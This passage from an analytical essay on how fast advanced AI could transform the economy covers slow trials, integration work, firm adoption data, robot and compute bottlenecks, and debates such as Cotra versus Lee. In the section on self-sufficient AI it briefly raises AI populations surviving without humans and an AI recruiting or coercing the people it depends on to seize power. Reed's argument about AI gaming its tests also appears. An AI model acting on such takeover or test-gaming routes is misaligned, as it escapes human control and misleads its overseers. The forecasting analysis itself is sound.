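If a much better drug prevented four-fifths of the fractures, the count after one year would be 60 against 12, a difference too large to reasonably put down to chance. Teslo notes that researchers can already stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well. So AI could shorten some trials by designing far more effective drugs, though researchers would still have to wait for side effects that take years to appear.

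Another way to avoid the wait is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find more of these early signs. But getting regulators to accept bone density took twelve years, which Teslo attributes mainly to scattered data, weak funding and an unclear approval process rather than to the science.

Slow trials also reduce how much thinking gets done, because companies have less reason to pay for research that takes a long time to earn money. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs that a drug works when the trial is for a blood cancer, but only about half the time for solid tumours. So even if most of the remaining work on a disease is thinking, slow trials may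 be why nobody has done it. Cheap AI research would weaken this effect, since companies would need to earn back less, but they would still have to pay for the trial.

Manufacturing would be a more informative test than either field, because it combines planning that AI might improve with equipment that takes time to build. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like to see someone study a solar-panel factory that had fully adopted AI, and measure how much faster it made panels or how much the panels improved. The most useful figure would be the factory's output from the machines it already had, since that would isolate the gain from better thinking.

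## The case that integration work sets the pace

Before a solar-panel factory could use the best AI available to make more panels, someone would have to connect the AI to the factory's machines and stock records, find out which sensors give wrong readings, and persuade the shift managers to follow its advice. Many who expect a slow takeoff think that this kind of work, or schlep, takes years however clever the AI is, and that the economy can change no faster than people get through it.

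### What counts as schlep

"Schlep" comes from the Yiddish for dragging something along. To separate it from other delays, suppose a technology already works well elsewhere, all the equipment has arrived, and the authorities have granted every permit. Any work that remains before a new user benefits is schlep. The table applies this test to a hospital that wants AI to read its X-rays.

| Kind of work | Example | How often people have to do it |
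|---|---|---|
| Invention | Training a model that can find tumours | Once for everyone |
| Construction | Making the scanners and computers | Once for each machine |
| Regulation | Approving the model for use on patients | Usually once for each country |
| Schlep | Linking the model to the hospital's records, checking it on the hospital's own patients, agreeing who acts on a warning | Once for each hospital, and again when something changes |

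Integration work overlaps with invention and regulation. Working out a better way to run a hospital ward is a small invention, and regulation creates integration work because hospital staff have to fill in the forms.

Because integration work has to be repeated at every site, it can cost far more than the technology. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one use. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train, and 100,000 firms each spend $100,000 on adapting it. Adaptation would then cost ten times as much as the model, and a better model would lower that cost only if it were easier to adapt.

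### Being able to automate and actually automating

AI forecasters use the word "schlep" mainly to explain why people hand work over to AI later than they could. Some expect that by the time firms have automated most jobs that take a remote expert a few days, AI will already be able to do projects that take months. Firms need time for the integration work, and AI companies may not want to release their best systems widely.

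The delay could be much shorter inside the AI companies. They understand the technology, and they don't need outside customers or a licence to automate their own research. Each new model also costs more to train than the last, while the effort of putting a model to work stays roughly constant, so at some point it becomes worthwhile to make better use of existing models. AI companies might therefore automate AI research years before anyone automates accountancy. In that case, schlep would delay impact takeoff but barely affect capability takeoff.

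Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would slow both. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its tests without getting much better at the jobs those tests are meant to represent.

Reed observes that AI companies now build many capabilities one at a time. Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI, says each exercise takes one engineer a week and is meant to correct a single failure. The internet supplied a vast record of actual programming work, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from the commentary. Simulations don't solve the problem if nobody in the data centre can tell good work from bad. Reed notes that even in programming, project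 maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one widely used test. Some of the necessary information, such as which product customers will prefer, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product.

The week of engineering is the weaker part of this argument, because if AI can do the engineering, a hundred thousand AI engineers could correct a hundred thousand failures in a week. It is harder to see how they would know which failures matter, or whether a correction worked outside the laboratory. The mathematical results of 2026 fit Reed's account, because a computer can check a proof without contact with customers.

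But Reed's conclusion also requires deployment to be slow, and software can reach millions of workplaces at once. What a surgeon learns from an operation mostly stays with her, whereas an AI company could use the records from a thousand hospitals to improve one model, if the hospitals agreed to share them.

### Why integration might take years

Any workplace depends on facts that nobody has written down. A clerk knows that one customer always pays, but late, and that a column labelled "delivery date" has held the order date since a software change in 2014. An AI can't deduce these facts, however intelligent it is, so it has to ask somebody or learn them by making mistakes.

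Some problems appear only once a firm starts using AI, which is one reason adopting it can make the firm worse off at first. McElheran and colleagues (2025) found early losses among industrial firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021. The losses varied with firms' age, strategy and management practices, and large established firms face higher adjustment costs than newcomers. The AI of those years was much cruder than today's, so losses may now differ in size, but firms still have to reorganise.

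Reorganising is slow partly because each job depends on other people's. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it. If coding takes 16 hours of a 40-hour week, doubling its speed saves eight hours. The team may save less, because the reviewers have more code to read.

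Cowen, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, doubts that standard growth models can handle AI takeoff. He compares AI to "some Star Trek technology" that has fallen into our backyard, and says the question is how long people will take to combine it with everything else they do. He expects government bodies and subsidised sectors to be the slowest users, and suggested that someone from the AI industry sit in on a university faculty senate meeting to be convinced of this. These sectors already make up a large part of the economy, and their share will grow as other sectors improve, because of Baumol's cost disease.

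Cowen also relies on the O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which one weak performer can ruin everyone else's work. Suppose a project succeeds only if all ten of its steps go right, and people get each step right 90 per cent of the time. The project then succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If AI takes over nine steps and gets each right 99.9 per cent of the time, the success rate rises to 89 per cent. A perfect AI would add less than one percentage point to that, because a person still does the tenth step. This supports Cowen's claim that people working with AI will hardly notice the difference between one AI model and the next. But the first AI more than doubled the success rate, so the O-ring model is a better reason to expect the gains to level off than to expect them to be small.

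Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. Growth of 2.5 rather than 2 per cent would make people 16 per cent richer after thirty years. He supports his guess partly by pointing to the remarkable steadiness of North American growth, which he admits he can't explain. World growth has been much less steady and sped up several times between 1500 and 1913. He also notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster. Factory owners spent much of that time waiting for cheap power and new buildings, so integration work explains only part of the delay.

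### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Benjamin Jones bases the case on the size of the change that explosive growth would require. His review of Davidson's 2021 growth report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, considers income per person growing at 30 per cent a year, which would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years (he rounds this to a thousand). He doesn't think anyone could achieve that with existing equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes made stables and coach drivers useless and required airports, supply chains and new skills. He thinks this growth rate would require an even bigger change in far less time. Pilots and aeroplane owners would also resist the change.

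Benjamin Jones's most telling evidence is that most people live in countries that haven't managed to use existing technologies. Consumption there is between a twentieth and a fifth of the level in the leading economies, and in some countries it is a hundredth. The designs and textbooks have been available for decades, so a lack of inventions can't be the main reason. Jones blames governance, including corruption, conflict and weak property rights.

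Davidson replies that skilled people are scarce too. When they move to a poor country, they typically earn almost as much as in a rich one, which suggests the country could produce much more if it had more of them. AI could supply that skill directly, for instance by advising workers in real time. This answer is reasonable for a clinic that lacks a specialist, but less convincing for a firm that doesn't invest because officials might seize its profits. The high salaries may also partly reflect foreign employers who bring their own equipment and management.

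Davidson also argues that large gains are possible without new infrastructure. If everyone consumed what people spending $1 million a year do now, average income would be about a hundred times higher, and growth of 30 per cent a year would reach that level in about 18 years. But those people spend money on large houses and on other people's time, and neither is easy to provide for eight billion people. His other example, that AI could give everyone as much legal advice, teaching and therapy as they wanted, is more plausible because few of those services need new buildings.

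Benjamin Jones answers that such services would become cheap and stop mattering much to GDP. He calculates that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50 per cent, whereas Davidson gets a fourfold increase. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution (σ), which Davidson sets at two-thirds. In the formula for unlimited productivity, Jones's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. The two end up closer than they began, since Jones finds 30 per cent growth more plausible for a decade than for a century, and Davidson agrees that political resistance could cause significant delay.

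### Five assumptions and a bet

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make a more recent version of the sceptical case. They accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 per cent a year is still extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast.

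They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7 per cent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time averages 16.6 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 per cent over the next ten for output to double in 15 years.

Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory and that an ordinary textbook model can produce it. But they think it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all hold, and several of those depend on integration.

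| Assumption | Connection with integration |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Direct: firms have to put AI to work in every sector |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Partial: spending shifts to messy jobs that firms can't fully automate, but also to scarce materials and human company |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Slight: this is mainly about incomes and demand |
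| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Partial: users have to install security fixes in time |
| AI automates research, and technology improves explosively | Partial: a new technology raises output only once firms adopt it |

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only 33 per cent of the time. But they are not independent, since an AI that could automate research would probably also be better at automating offices and repairing software. The fifth assumption may also be unnecessary. In the main mechanism Moll and Imas describe, machines replace labour so that labour no longer limits growth, and this could work for a while without faster research. The first assumption, which most concerns schlep, looks hardest to do without.

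Moll has bet $40,000 on his view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Three other people have made similar bets for larger sums. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count as explosive growth. At these odds, Moll profits on average only if the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent.

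The bet tests only part of the essay's claim. Growth of 12 per cent in 2032 would contradict the essay, but Moll would still win the bet. Explosive growth in 2037 would also contradict the essay, but it would come too late to affect the bet.

### How far integration has got

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, with most of the change in the labour market yet to come.

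*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the start of October 2026. Over those ten and a half months, the ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.21 to 0.33. If that ratio keeps growing at the same rate, 90 per cent of businesses will use AI by about 2033.

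Most businesses are small, so the average adoption rate mostly reflects small firms. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50. He also points out that the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services, and since October 2026 it has had to ask about "Super Intelligence", which could confuse some businesses.

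Other sources give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for AI at more than half. The data apparently come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, whose customers are probably quicker than average to buy new software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

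Firms that use AI may use it very little. More than two-thirds of those executives use it regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of American businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" and finds that measured productivity gains are smaller than executives think. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cutting costs.

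In *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, Rinehart attributes shallow adoption to the need to clean up data, redesign workflows and move workers to tasks where AI helps. The figures fit this explanation, but they would look similar if AI's own limitations had caused the delay. For most of the three years the executives were describing, AI could reliably do only short tasks. If firms had little reason to reorganise until 2026, low use in early 2026 is weak evidence that reorganising takes a decade.

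The executives' expectations are low too. They predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or just under half a point a year, which is close to Cowen's guess. They know their own firms well but may know much less about what AI will be able to do by 2029.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software security is a good place to study schlep on its own because repairing a program doesn't require building a factory, permits rarely matter, and people can do all the work remotely.

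AI has become very good at finding the flaws that attackers exploit, but the people who maintain the software still have to reproduce each flaw, judge whether it matters, and change the code without breaking other programs that depend on it. Every user then has to install the new version. Many maintainers are volunteers working in their spare time, so an AI that found flaws ten times faster might only add to their backlog.

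AI can write repairs as well, but somebody has to decide whether to trust them. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean because Lean defines exactly what a correct proof is. Most programs have no exact definition of correct behaviour, so a repair may pass every test and still remove an odd behaviour that a hospital in another country relies on. Often only the maintainer would think of that.

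### Whether AI could do the schlep

Most schlep is cognitive labour. A remote worker could read the manual for an old accounting system, clean its data, write the code that connects it to a new one and test the result on last year's invoices. An AI that can replace remote workers should therefore be able to do much of the work of installing itself, and firms that now wait months for a consultant could start the same day.

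AI also has an advantage over a human consultant, who can work in only one hospital at a time even after fitting AI into fifty. An AI with the same experience could work in every hospital at once. Some of the work that people now repeat at each site would then need to be done only once. How much depends on how similar the sites are.

The gains may also speed up as AI takes over neighbouring steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several in a row as a "chain". Suppose a job has six steps that each take a person an hour, and that checking each chain takes the person half an hour. If AI does the second, fourth and sixth steps, there are three chains to check, and the job takes the person 4.5 hours instead of six. If AI does all six steps, there is only one chain to check, and the job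 takes the person half an hour. Small gains today could therefore be followed by much larger ones soon, when AI can do the steps in between.

Other parts of schlep would still take time:

- **Waiting for things to happen.** A firm closes its annual accounts once a year, and a rare fault may not appear for several years. AI can practise on old records, but those don't show how staff will behave once the AI is there.
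- **Other people's time and consent.** Staff have to learn new routines, and managers have to decide who answers for mistakes. AI can explain a change well, but it can't make a department accept it.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** AI can interview workers and watch them, as in the Cotra–Lee debate, but people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help.
- **Physical installation.** Until there are enough capable robots, people have to move the machines and run the cables.

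New firms could avoid some of this because they have no old organisation to change. Reed suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves, one after another, instead of selling AI to the firms already there. That should be quickest in businesses such as insurance or translation, which need little equipment. A new hospital would still need a building and patients who trust it.

How long schlep delays the economy depends on how long it takes at each firm and how many firms go through it at once. If AI cut integration to a year and every firm started together, schlep alone would not rule out a fast takeoff. If most firms waited to see how the first ones did, and others waited for them in turn, the economy could take five or ten years to integrate AI, even if each firm needed only one. Competition would hurry the laggards in some industries, but probably not in universities.

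If AI is starting to do its own integration, the time between a firm's first use of AI and a measurable gain in productivity should shrink with each generation of models. Firms that already use AI should also spread it quickly to more of their functions without hiring more consultants and engineers. The earliest sign should come from software security, where there are no machines to install. If AI-written repairs reach users about as fast as AI finds flaws, maintainers will have found a way to trust the repairs. If unrepaired flaws pile up even after AI has become good at writing repairs, it will be hard to believe that AI can soon take over integration work in hospitals and factories.

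## Which AI systems can redesign production and which cannot remove their own constraints

An AI system that can install itself in a factory may still leave the factory's slowest step as slow as before. How much it shortens a bottleneck depends on which of four things it can do: perform a task within the existing process, design a better process, put that design into practice, or remove the limits on its own growth. Forecasters often confuse these abilities, usually by assuming that a clever design will change the economy.

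### Four abilities in one factory

Suppose a factory makes large electrical transformers, which change the voltage of a power supply. Each transformer needs three copper coils, and a skilled worker takes two weeks to wind each coil by hand. With 30 winders, the factory finishes five transformers a week (these figures are invented).

| Ability | What the AI does | Transformers per week |
|---|---|---|
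| Doing a task | Draws up each customer's design in an hour instead of six weeks | 5 |
| Redesigning on paper | Works out a new coil that a machine could wind in a day | 5 |
| Carrying out the redesign | Gets the winding machines built, tests the coil, persuades customers to accept it and retrains the staff | 8, the most the test bay can handle |
| Removing its own limits | Obtains more of whatever it is short of, such as chips or electricity | No direct effect, but the next redesign may go faster |

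Using AI to draw up the designs faster is *drop-in automation*, since the AI replaces the engineers and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Each customer gets a transformer about six weeks sooner, but the factory still makes five a week. Switching to a machine-wound coil is *process redesign*, which eliminates the scarce task, but only once somebody has built the machines.

Even an excellent design may not reach production. The new coil might overheat after months at full load, and electricity companies that expect a transformer to last for decades will want test results. The owner also has to pay for the winding machines, and may be in no hurry if the order book is already full. An AI that can only send drawings to the owner can do little about these obstacles.

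An AI that carries out the redesign may still be unable to relieve its own shortage. Data centres need transformers to connect to the grid, so three more transformers a week will help an AI company run more AI if it has chips waiting for electricity. The extra transformers won't help if the company is short of chips, and redesigning chip production is a separate and much harder job.

Conversely, an AI might be very good at making its own software more efficient but useless in an electrical transformer factory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models this case by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In the model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not.

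These differences affect how long bottlenecks last. With drop-in automation of the other tasks, the weak link lasts as long as it would have anyway. Redesign can remove it, but then something else becomes the bottleneck, as the test bay does here. An AI that can also remove its own limits could resolve each later bottleneck faster than the one before.

In the earlier example, five three-year bottlenecks take 15 years to clear one after another. If an AI's own growth halves the time needed for each successive bottleneck, the total falls to 5.8 years, more than half of it spent on the first. But if half of each three-year period is construction and waiting that the AI cannot shorten, the total is 10.4 years. An AI that grows quickly therefore has to speed up construction as well as thinking to get the full reduction.

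### Self-sufficient AI

The extreme case of an AI that can remove its own constraints is *self-sufficient AI*, a term Cotra proposed as a forecasting target in a January 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence. The term means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She prefers it to "artificial general intelligence", which people define so differently that some think it already exists.

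To meet the definition, AI must actually do the work, not just be able to do it. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient and might lose electricity before it could build enough robots. Cotra considers this requirement a strength. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

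In her account, with no people left, the AIs could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new power sources to keep growing. As they used up one material or source of energy, they would have to find another.

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how long AI will take to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

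#### Robot brains and robot bodies

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and the remaining limit would be the number of robots. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that factories would still have to build each robot even if robot abilities jumped overnight.

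Lee thinks robot bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with the right force. Human bodies can also work for decades and heal when injured. A robot would be no use to a business if its elbow motor wore out after a week. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

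His pessimism comes from machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly a decade ago, but the remaining 1 per cent took far longer than people expected.

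Reliability matters even more for self-sufficient AI than for ordinary businesses. Suppose a robot breaks down after 100 hours of work, and another robot needs 20 hours to repair it. Robots then spend a fifth of their working time on repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, they can do nothing except repair one another. This problem is easy to miss today because human mechanics do the repairs.

Redesign could make up for some of the robots' weaknesses. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra thinks very capable AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the new technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has much evidence on this question, and their disagreement about it probably explains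 a good part of the gap between their forecasts.

#### Unwritten knowledge and profit

The two also disagree about whether AI could learn the unwritten knowledge of workers in chip factories. Cotra argues that it could work out the missing parts by trial and error. That seems plausible where failures are frequent and inexpensive, but it would be much slower where each trial takes weeks, as it may if a chip has to pass through hundreds of steps before anyone can test it.

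Clara Collier, the moderator, suggested that profit would drive automation faster in chip factories than on pavements. Lee was unsure. Replacing factory workers with drop-in automation would save their salaries, but he doubted it would raise output much, since machines probably do most of the routine work already.

Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought the obstacle might be transferring the Taiwanese experts' knowledge to new sites. If he is right, AI that had this knowledge would be worth far more than the salaries it saves, which would support Cotra's claim that companies will try hard to train it.

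#### What each would watch for

Cotra and Lee would both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots that factories make. Cotra would like a graph of progress in robotic hands, and would expect general-purpose robots to improve noticeably within a couple of years. If they stagnated, she would push back her forecast for this route. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair.

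If specialised machines spread rapidly but humanoids stayed rare, Lee and Cotra would draw different conclusions. Lee would take this as a sign that people remain essential, because he expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest. Cotra would count any spread of automation through chip and power production as progress towards self-sufficiency, though she grants that the last step might need humanoids or something more exotic.

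She most wants someone to map the whole production chain behind AI and count the people it cannot do without. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions. Tracking that number would be more informative than waiting to see whether it reaches zero. A fall to a few thousand would already alarm someone worried about AI seizing power, because an AI might be able to recruit or coerce that many people.

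### Tasks that machines can never do, by assumption

Lee suspects that some physical jobs may always need people, and a similar idea appears in growth theory. Restrepo's proof that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work assumes that AI can do any job with a finite amount of computing power. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops this assumption for some physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for computers, while arithmetic is easy for them.

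Bara lets at least one essential physical task require infinite computing power, so no machine can ever do it. People then keep doing that task, and workers' share of national income does not shrink towards zero. The same can happen if the task needs a finite amount of computing power but the world's computing power stops growing before there is enough to automate it.

The first of these results does little more than restate its assumption. If no machine can ever do an essential job, people will always do it. Bara gives evidence that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones, but not that they need an infinite amount. The paper says that continued growth in computing power would automate any task that needs a finite amount.

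A numerical example with finite costs illustrates how long that could take. There are two tasks, cognitive and physical, and output is the square root of their product:

output = √(cognitive work × physical work)

People can supply a billion hours of work a year. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The world's computers can initially perform 10²² operations a year, and this capacity grows by 22 per cent annually. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, when computing power is ten times higher. Doing all the physical work requires 100 million times the initial computing power, which takes 92 years to reach.

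Those dates depend almost entirely on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would shorten the 92 years to about 15. The example's starting capacity also looks too low. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI capacity as about 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. Correcting this cuts the wait to about six years, even with annual growth of 22 per cent. However, the example also understates the work to be replaced, because a billion hours is the work of only about half a million people.

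A physical task that machines can never do would not stop growth in this model. If the number of workers and their productivity stayed constant, output would grow half as fast as computing power, or about 10 per cent a year, forever. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, so more cognitive work can always make up for a fixed amount of physical work. With σ below 1, output would reach a ceiling. Bara's result is therefore about who earns the income, and it gives little support to the claim that physical work will hold back a takeoff.

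The model also takes the list of tasks as given, but redesigning production can make a task less necessary. Factory-wired houses, for example, would reduce the need to rewire old ones. Proving that machines cannot do a task therefore would not show that production will always need it.

### Computing power as the limit on AI research

AI research is a convenient test of whether a system can remove its own constraints, because AI could do most of the work inside a data centre. Some people hope that automating this research would be enough to remove the other constraints too. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario in which automated AI engineers are "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

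Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. They train a model, measure how well it performs, and try again. If an AI company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Computing power could therefore be a bottleneck in a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without new hardware.

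Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with this formula:

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. F is research effort, which combines computing power for experiments with cognitive labour. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain gets harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

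Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so cognitive labour grows with A. If the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and computing power is above 1, research effort grows too, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier estimates suggest this is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress explodes only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

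#### Two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace it |
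| Experiments close in size to the company's largest models | −0.10 | Labour can hardly replace them at all |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ so much because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at the frontier still rose faster than wages.

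Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate in effect depends only on how headcount moved with prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used about 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs used 10 per cent. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

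The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different method, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that computing power does put a ceiling on research. The uncertainty range around 0.89 includes 1. All the data also come from before AI did much research, so they show how well extra people replaced chips, not how well extraordinarily good researchers would.

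### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' usual values of σ would overstate the bottleneck. If labour and computing power matter equally and σ is 0.71, a value based on American manufacturing, unlimited cognitive labour could make AI software improve only about 6 times faster than today. If σ is 0.83, the limit is 32 times. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible.

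He has several reasons. Unlike a washing-machine factory, which cannot learn much by making tiny washing machines, AI researchers can test ideas on small models. They can also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of having more workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. An economy usually adapts to an abundant input over years or decades, whereas fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

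Davidson's most important point is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the scale of the largest training runs count. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run far fewer of those experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. That reply is good but not decisive, since the number of researchers rose enormously over the same decade and may have made up for having fewer such experiments.

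*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides better evidence on how much computing power good judgement can save. It gave AI models and human experts eight research tasks, such as choosing training data. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Participants planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power (a factor of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

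This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. It would reach a factor of 100 in about sixteen months at the recent pace, or in more than six years at the older one. But the models' final scores have improved steadily without accelerating, so AI is getting much quicker at matching the experts without improving as fast at surpassing them. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with fast feedback that fit on one chip. The results therefore favour Davidson on small experiments but leave open whether large ones are necessary.

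More computing power doesn't help an AI system that can't use it well. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent repeated its research projects on much faster chips, but an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was limited by its weak experiment design. As AI gets better at designing experiments, computing power is more likely to become the bottleneck.

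### The exchange over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a detailed model of a software intelligence explosion. The model estimates how long each step would take human researchers without extra computing power, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. Steve Newman criticises the model in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*.

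| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at the start |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times |
| From there to a superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times |
| From there to AI far better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times |

Newman objected that AI development includes far more than running experiments. People also clean data, design tests and consult specialists in fields such as medicine. If AI didn't help with even 1 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 100 times.

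Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" in the model must be at least as good as the best people at essentially every activity that could hold up the work. If such AIs also run 30 times faster than people, even the activity they are worst at goes 30 times faster. As a comparison, he said that a billion copies of the best mathematicians, each thinking a thousand times faster, would surely make progress in pure mathematics more than a thousand times faster, however varied the work is.

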